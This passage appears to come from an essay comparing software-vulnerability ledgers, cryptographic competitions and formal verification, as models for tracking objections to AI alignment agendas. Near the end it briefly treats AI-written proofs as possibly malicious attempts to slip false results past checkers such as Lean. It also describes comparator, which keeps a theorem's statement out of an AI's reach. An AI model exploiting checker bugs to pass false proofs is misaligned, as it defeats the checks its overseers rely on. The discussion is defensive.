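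Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, it adds the status and severity ratings. When the deadline passes, it reveals which program the flaw is in and publishes the original document. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the document.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding's hash stays in the ledger permanently, even if Anthropic withdraws the finding. If Anthropic publishes the wrong CVE number, it crosses the number out but leaves it visible. The Shallow Review's editors, by contrast, removed the invented critique without leaving any record of it.

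METR could use hashes for the issues it resolves by private correspondence. If it published the hash of Anthropic's reply on the day it dropped an issue, and Anthropic later released the reply, readers could check that it was the same one. METR would have to add random characters to a short reply before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess likely replies and hash each one until they found a match.

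The ledger has had errors. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found several entries whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, perhaps because someone else had found the flaws first.

According to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, CISA edits entries in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in place and publishes no readable list of the edits, so the site checks the catalogue every hour and logs each change. Someone could do the same for the web pages where researchers publish alignment agendas, which would show when an author had narrowed a claim without saying so.

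### More flaws than anyone can check

The number of CVE records for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, according to VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 and a rival count, made the next morning, as 97,664. The rival's count for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited 1,363 of the 2026 flaws, or about 1.4%. That share has stayed about the same, so the number of exploited flaws is rising along with the total. CISA's catalogue is much more selective, with 324 additions in the year to November 27, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The Ghost flaw is on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws.

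Some CVE records don't describe a real vulnerability. Jericho (2026) explains that the Linux kernel team knowingly assigns CVE numbers to some harmless bugs, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". This makes the team less likely to miss a dangerous bug, but it leaves other people to sort the dangerous bugs from the harmless ones.

The US standards agency, NIST, which maintains the National Vulnerability Database, used to do much of that sorting. Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. They processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024.

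On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). NIST moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, but anyone can email to request an analysis.

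NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record had already given one. That organisation may be the software's maker, so readers will more often have to rely on a company's rating of a flaw in its own software.

"Not Scheduled" would be a useful label for an alignment register because the status "open" doesn't distinguish an objection that experts have argued over for years from one that nobody has examined.

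Anthropic's ledger shows a similar backlog. As of November 2, 2026, the company's models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws, and 7,349 of them had ledger entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of these entries.

| State of the entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
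| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the 217 fixes a staggering failure. Anthropic's summary gives 629 patched flaws because it counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, but the ledger marks only 217 of these as "fixed". VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, used the less favourable number. Even by Anthropic's count, only about 12% of the flaws it had reported had a patch, up from 6% in May, calculated from figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

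Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers can get a very different impression. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

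Finding software flaws now takes little effort, but checking and fixing them still takes people's time. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff and partners had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Alignment researchers could soon have the same problem, since a language model can write hundreds of plausible objections to an agenda in an afternoon. If a register accepted them all, the good ones would be hard to find, and authors would have another reason not to reply.

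### Breaking designs before anyone uses them

A CVE record usually describes a flaw in software that people can already run. An alignment agenda is more like a design for a new cipher, which cryptographers try to break before anyone relies on it. NIST has chosen several of its cryptographic standards through public competitions, and these left good records of the objections to each design.

In 2007 NIST announced a competition for a new hash function, to be called SHA-3. NIST received 64 entries and accepted 51. European cryptographers set up a public wiki, the SHA-3 Zoo, with a page for each known candidate and a table of the attacks on it. Each row gave the type of attack, the version it worked on, the computation and memory it required, and a link to the paper. The front page showed the best attack on each candidate, so readers could quickly compare them all.

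The number of attempts an attack needs matters because anyone can attack a hash function by brute force. Two documents with the same hash are called a collision, and finding one for a 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A method that needs 2¹²⁰ counts as an attack on the design, even though no computer could carry it out.

The tables also included attacks on weakened versions. Keccak, the eventual winner, scrambles its input in 24 rounds. During the competition, cryptographers found practical collisions for a version with four. The attack didn't threaten the full design, but it gave readers an idea of how much safety margin was left. (The hashes in Anthropic's ledger come from SHA-3.)

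About ten teams conceded that their designs were broken, and those designs stayed on the list with the attacks listed beside them. After each round, NIST published a status report explaining why it had kept or dropped the candidates.

NIST began another competition in 2016, for encryption and signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. Two well-regarded candidates fell in 2022.

Rainbow, a signature method from 2005, was one of NIST's three signature finalists. In February 2022, Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack recovered the secret key in 53 hours on average for the smallest parameters in Rainbow's second-round submission. Larger parameters would have resisted it but made Rainbow bigger and slower. NIST left Rainbow out of the standards it announced that July. By the definitions used here, the objection is conceded for the smallest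 parameters and narrowed for the design as a whole.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, seemed to be doing better when NIST advanced it to a fourth round for further study on July 5, 2022. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack, based on a theorem from 1997, that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers soon posted a notice that their method and the one it was based on "are insecure and should not be used".

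Part of that objection was already on record. SIKE's users had to publish some extra information about their secret calculations, and in 2017 Christophe Petit had shown how to exploit it against variants with unusual parameters. His attack didn't work on SIKE itself, so SIKE remained a candidate. Castryck and Decru later used the same information to break SIKE. Related methods that don't publish it survived, so it would have been wrong to record only that this family of methods was broken.

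A register of alignment objections should therefore keep counterexamples that defeat only a variant of a proposal. The competitions are a reason to record failed attacks too. Cryptographers trust a design partly because many capable people have tried for years to break it, although SIKE shows that this can mislead. An alignment agenda with no recorded objections may have survived such scrutiny or may never have been examined. The review of DeepMind's safety case is unusual in stating how much time the critics spent.

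Incentives probably explain much of the difference. Breaking a finalist earns a cryptographer a reputation, and many of the attackers had entered their own designs in the competition. NIST also had to choose a winner, so it had to decide which attacks mattered. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge resembled these competitions, but it offered its prizes to people who proposed solutions, and ARC did most of the work of finding flaws in them.

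### Reporting flaws in AI systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes bringing some of the methods of software security to general-purpose AI. It makes three recommendations. Researchers should report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing. AI companies should accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith. Somebody should build a way to send each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's models.

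Parts of this now exist. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, published a legal promise of this kind that AI companies can adopt. Many forms exist too, but none is standard yet. Even if the forms stayed different, a shared identifier for each flaw would let two companies tell that they were looking at the same one.

These systems are for AI products that people can already test. If the approval-trained homework helper gave children false answers, a parent could report it, but someone who thought Approval Training would fail with much more capable models would have no product to name on the form.

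### When nobody can run the attack

The comparison with security is weakest on evidence. Castryck and Decru published a program with their paper, and anyone could run it and watch it recover a secret key, which left little to argue about. Security researchers can't always provide a working demonstration, and the "disputed" tag exists because some reports remain a matter of opinion. But they can provide one often enough that maintainers commonly ask for it before taking a report seriously.

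Some objections in alignment come close to a working attack. Anyone can check the arithmetic showing that a probe for cities gets a perfect score from contrast-consistent search, or that Armstrong's robot incurs no penalty while it builds a helper. Both objections target a formula, so their authors could say exactly what would go wrong. Soares's sharp left turn doesn't target a formula, and nobody can demonstrate it yet because it concerns models that don't exist. Requiring a working attack would exclude it from the register, along with many of the objections that worry researchers most.

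Experiments on today's models are a partial substitute, much like attacks on a version of a hash function with fewer rounds. A cryptographer who breaks four rounds out of 24 knows that 20 are left, but an alignment researcher who tries to make a current model deceive its raters can't measure how far that model is from the ones the objection is about, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

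## How formal verification records what is not proved

Engineers can sometimes settle a dispute about a program by proving that it works on every input. In formal verification, they write a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it. Software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks each step of the proof.

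If a proof assistant accepts a proof, critics don't have to search it for a bad step. They can still object that the specification describes the wrong property, that the proof relies on a false assumption, or that the proof assistant has a bug. Anyone can read and dispute the specification, proof assistants can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and some projects publish lists of bugs in the proof assistant.

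### A gap that later theorems inherit

Someone using Lean who wants to rely on a lemma before proving it can write `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean lets them continue but adds an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, called `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, whether directly or through other theorems.

Suppose one file contains the first three statements below, and a second file imports it and adds the fourth.

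| Statement | Proof | Is `sorryAx` in its axiom list? |
|---|---|---|
| L1: odd + odd = even | `sorry` | Yes |
| L2: even + even = even | Complete | No |
| T1: the sum of four odd numbers is even | Uses L1 twice, then L2 | Yes |
| T2: the sum of eight odd numbers is even | Uses T1 twice, then L2 | Yes |

The word "sorry" doesn't appear in the second file, and the editor puts a blue double check mark beside T2. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that this mark doesn't rule out gaps in the theorems that T2 depends on. But running `#print axioms` on T2 shows `sorryAx`. Once someone proves L1 and Lean rechecks the files, `sorryAx` disappears from all three lists, and nobody has to update a status by hand.

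An author can also state the unproved claim as an assumption in the theorem, where this command won't report it. A user in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2022) gives the example of a lemma that 3 = 4 if 1 = 2. The proof is valid, and the command lists no axioms. T1 could likewise begin "If the sum of two odd numbers is always even", and the command would no longer list `sorryAx`. This resembles an objection marked "narrowed", because readers can see the added assumption only if they read the whole statement.

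The axiom list worked as intended for a false proof from September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean cut pieces out of a string. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits, a security company, used the two results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, and chose to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

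The blue check marks also appeared beside this proof, but its axiom list contained a fourth axiom besides Lean's three standard ones. The fourth had `native_decide` in its name, which meant the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed part of the bug within about three hours and the rest within five days.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

Axiom lists don't cover assumptions about the physical world, so people have to write those down themselves. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), do this unusually thoroughly. Their *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions.

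| Area | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines, on ARM chips, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles caches and address translation correctly |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in the right state |
| Virtual memory | The developers thought of every condition the kernel must meet |
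| Direct memory access | No other device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Side channels | The model includes every way that secrets can leak |

The developers admit that the last assumption is false. They explain that their proof of confidentiality covers only the leaks in their model, which excludes timing leaks. They also write that "you have to trust us" about virtual memory, because the computer can't check whether they have forgotten a condition.

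An earlier article, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. For some types of chip, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so users of those chips can drop that assumption.

It would be hard to leave a piece of the kernel's C code off the list by accident. A forum answer in *Which code is verified?* explains that the main proof fails unless every function the kernel calls has either a proof or an explicit assumption. By contrast, METR learned that Anthropic had dropped an assumption from its sabotage report only by comparing the report with the previous one.

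### A public list of bugs in the checker

A soundness bug is especially serious because it lets someone prove a false statement, and then no theorem is safe. Coq's *critical-bugs.md* lists the critical bugs found in stable releases since version 8.0. The copy that came with version 8.20 lists about 50 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. One fixed bug made Coq treat True and False as the same when it translated them into another programming language.

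This is the entry for one of the unfixed bugs, slightly simplified.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Module functors |
| Introduced | A link to the change that caused it |
| Versions affected | 8.6 to now |
| Versions of the separate checker affected | None |
| Found by | Jason Gross |
| Issue number | 12155 |
| Exploit | See the issue |
| Risk | Moderate without the separate checker, none with it |

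Entries for fixed bugs also give the version that contains the fix, and often the fix's date and author. Many fields contain only a question mark, which marks the answer as unknown. The list has no field for who should fix a bug or which published proofs relied on it. Someone with an old proof has to find out which version checked it and go through the list themselves.

The bug in the table is in Rocq's command for listing assumptions. A programmer can turn off one of Rocq's safety checks, prove a falsehood, and pass it on in a way that loses Rocq's record that the check was off. The command then reports no assumptions. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* rates the bug's severity 6.8 out of 10 and lists versions up to 9.2.0 as affected. Users can protect themselves by running the separate checker, but they need to know about the bug first, which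 is a good reason to keep unfixed bugs on the list.

Lean had two soundness bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this bug didn't affect people who used comparator, a tool that rechecks a finished proof separately from any code that might interfere with the check.

The other bug did affect them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Ramana Kumar with finding it and Kiran Gopinathan with reporting it. Someone had used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, according to a post-mortem quoted by skybrian. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two checkers.

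In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that it doesn't matter if AI models write nonsense proofs, because the checker will reject them. This is still a good argument about honest mistakes, since nobody is likely to hit two unrelated bugs by chance, but it is weaker when an author is trying to get a false proof past the checker. According to Lean's manual, users should treat unreviewed proofs written by AI as possibly malicious.

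### Bugs in the code around the proof

Most of the problems in verified software have come from parts the proof didn't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

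| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocol code | 0 |

The proofs were correct, but the code around them violated their assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that focused on the boundaries between the verified code and the code around it, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A list of a proof's assumptions is useful because it shows testers where to look for such bugs.

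A more recent example is lean-zip, a verified library for compressing files. The kirancodes blog describes a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The library tries to allocate that much memory without checking the size, and crashes. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had verified the code that reads the header.

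Errors in a specification can be harder to notice because the program may run perfectly. Libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM, an encryption standard that came out of NIST's competition for methods to withstand quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM takes a compressed number x, multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A programmer can do the rounding by adding half the divisor first and then rounding down:

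⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that the specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is correct for the opposite step, which divides by 3,329. If x is 0 and d is 1, the result should be 0, but the specification gives 832. The program used the correct formula.

A proof that the program met this specification should have failed. According to Symbolic Software, the project's build settings made the proof assistant accept that part unchecked, although the documentation listed it as verified. In another file, a lemma stated that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit. The documentation also listed this file as verified, but a comment at the top gave it a weaker status and the default settings skipped the check.

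Symbolic Software was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, so its comments on the company's motives deserve some caution, but anyone can check the arithmetic. None of these mistakes made the program behave incorrectly. Lean's axiom list would probably have prevented the confusion because it comes from the proofs themselves, whereas Cryspen's status table was a separate document that someone had to keep accurate.

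### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Verifying seL4 had taken 20 person-years. Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and had to fix them before it could finish the proofs.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service normally runs small test programs on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether a library crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs are limited to inputs of that size and to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

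These limits are easy to understand, and a critic can use them to see which objections still apply. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could pass, because the property doesn't require the right output. A library with a dangerous function could also pass if none of the test programs call that function. Another limit is that most personal computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86.

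Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts Claude's output for the project at a billion lines of Rocq. Nobody is going to read proofs of that length, so Rocq's list of critical bugs matters to anyone who relies on them. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, looks back at a time when critics thought verification would never be practical. In the 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues have read it, used it and argued about it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs.

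Computers now check proofs, but people still need to debate what a proof should establish. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The upside-down photographs are an example, since improving the proof would not rule them out.

### An assumption list for alignment claims

Alignment researchers could mark unsupported claims, and every conclusion that depends on them, as Lean does with gaps in proofs. In Approval Training, the conclusion that the model will answer truthfully (C) depends on the claim that raters prefer true answers (A). If A lacked adequate support, the entries for both A and C would carry a mark like Lean's `sorry`. A safety case for the homework helper that relied on C would also carry the mark, even if the people who wrote it had never heard of the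 dispute about A.

Overman and Bayati adapted the attainable utility penalty without mentioning Armstrong's counterexample about the helper robot. A register linking their method to the original penalty would have automatically shown readers the counterexample. Someone would still have had to decide whether the counterexample applied to the adapted method, because changing a method can remove an old flaw. Lean doesn't have this difficulty, since a proof either uses a lemma or doesn't.

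People would also have to enter the links by hand, and the libcrux documentation shows how a record kept by hand can go wrong. An outsider can help catch errors by comparing the record with the work. For SP1, software that lets a computer prove it has run a program correctly, the Ethereum Foundation compared the assumptions in the public announcement of SP1's verification with the axioms in the code. A reviewer of an alignment paper could similarly compare the claims in the abstract with the assumptions in the main text.

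Some alignment arguments are mathematical enough to check in Lean. Trying to formalize the prover-estimator debate theorem, for example, might well have exposed its faulty definition of stability sooner. But Lean still couldn't show whether the questions people care about have stable arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence for a safety case, but calls for traceable assumptions and evidence that the verified model matches the real system.

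### Nobody has a specification of an aligned system

NIST had published a standard for ML-KEM, so Symbolic Software could show that libcrux's specification was wrong. Alignment has no such standard, so a proof that a model meets one researcher's specification wouldn't address the objection of a critic who wanted a different specification.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to prove that an AI's effects on the world will be acceptable. This requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of the acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the proof. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds related work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Because AI progressed faster than it had expected, ARIA moved £18 million from training models to tools for formal methods. It hopes that guarantees will eventually let AI run machinery and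 other physical systems that now need constant human oversight.

Sceptics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, argues that proofs apply to symbols and models, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model's approximation of that world. A supporter replied in the comments that by 2026 AI would probably prove theorems as well as people with PhDs, which would "open the floodgates" to safety applications.

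The supporter was right about theorem proving, as the 123 libraries show, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer the sceptics' objection, which is about the model of the world. The seL4 developers needed seven assumptions for a small piece of software whose behaviour they could define exactly. A comparable list for an AI that gives medical advice would have to include assumptions about how patients' bodies respond to treatment and whether patients follow the advice.

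Formal guarantees seem much more feasible for the ordinary software and machinery around an AI. RobotCorp, the imaginary company whose AI writes code for robots, could try to prove that its controller never tells a robot arm to move faster than a set speed, whatever the AI writes. The proof would rely on assumptions about the motors and sensors, but it wouldn't need a definition of alignment.

Lean's manual lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for comparator, its strictest check. A person first writes the theorem's statement in a file that the AI can't change, and the AI supplies only the proof. To use this for Approval Training, someone would have to state "the model answers truthfully" mathematically in that file, which nobody knows how to do yet.
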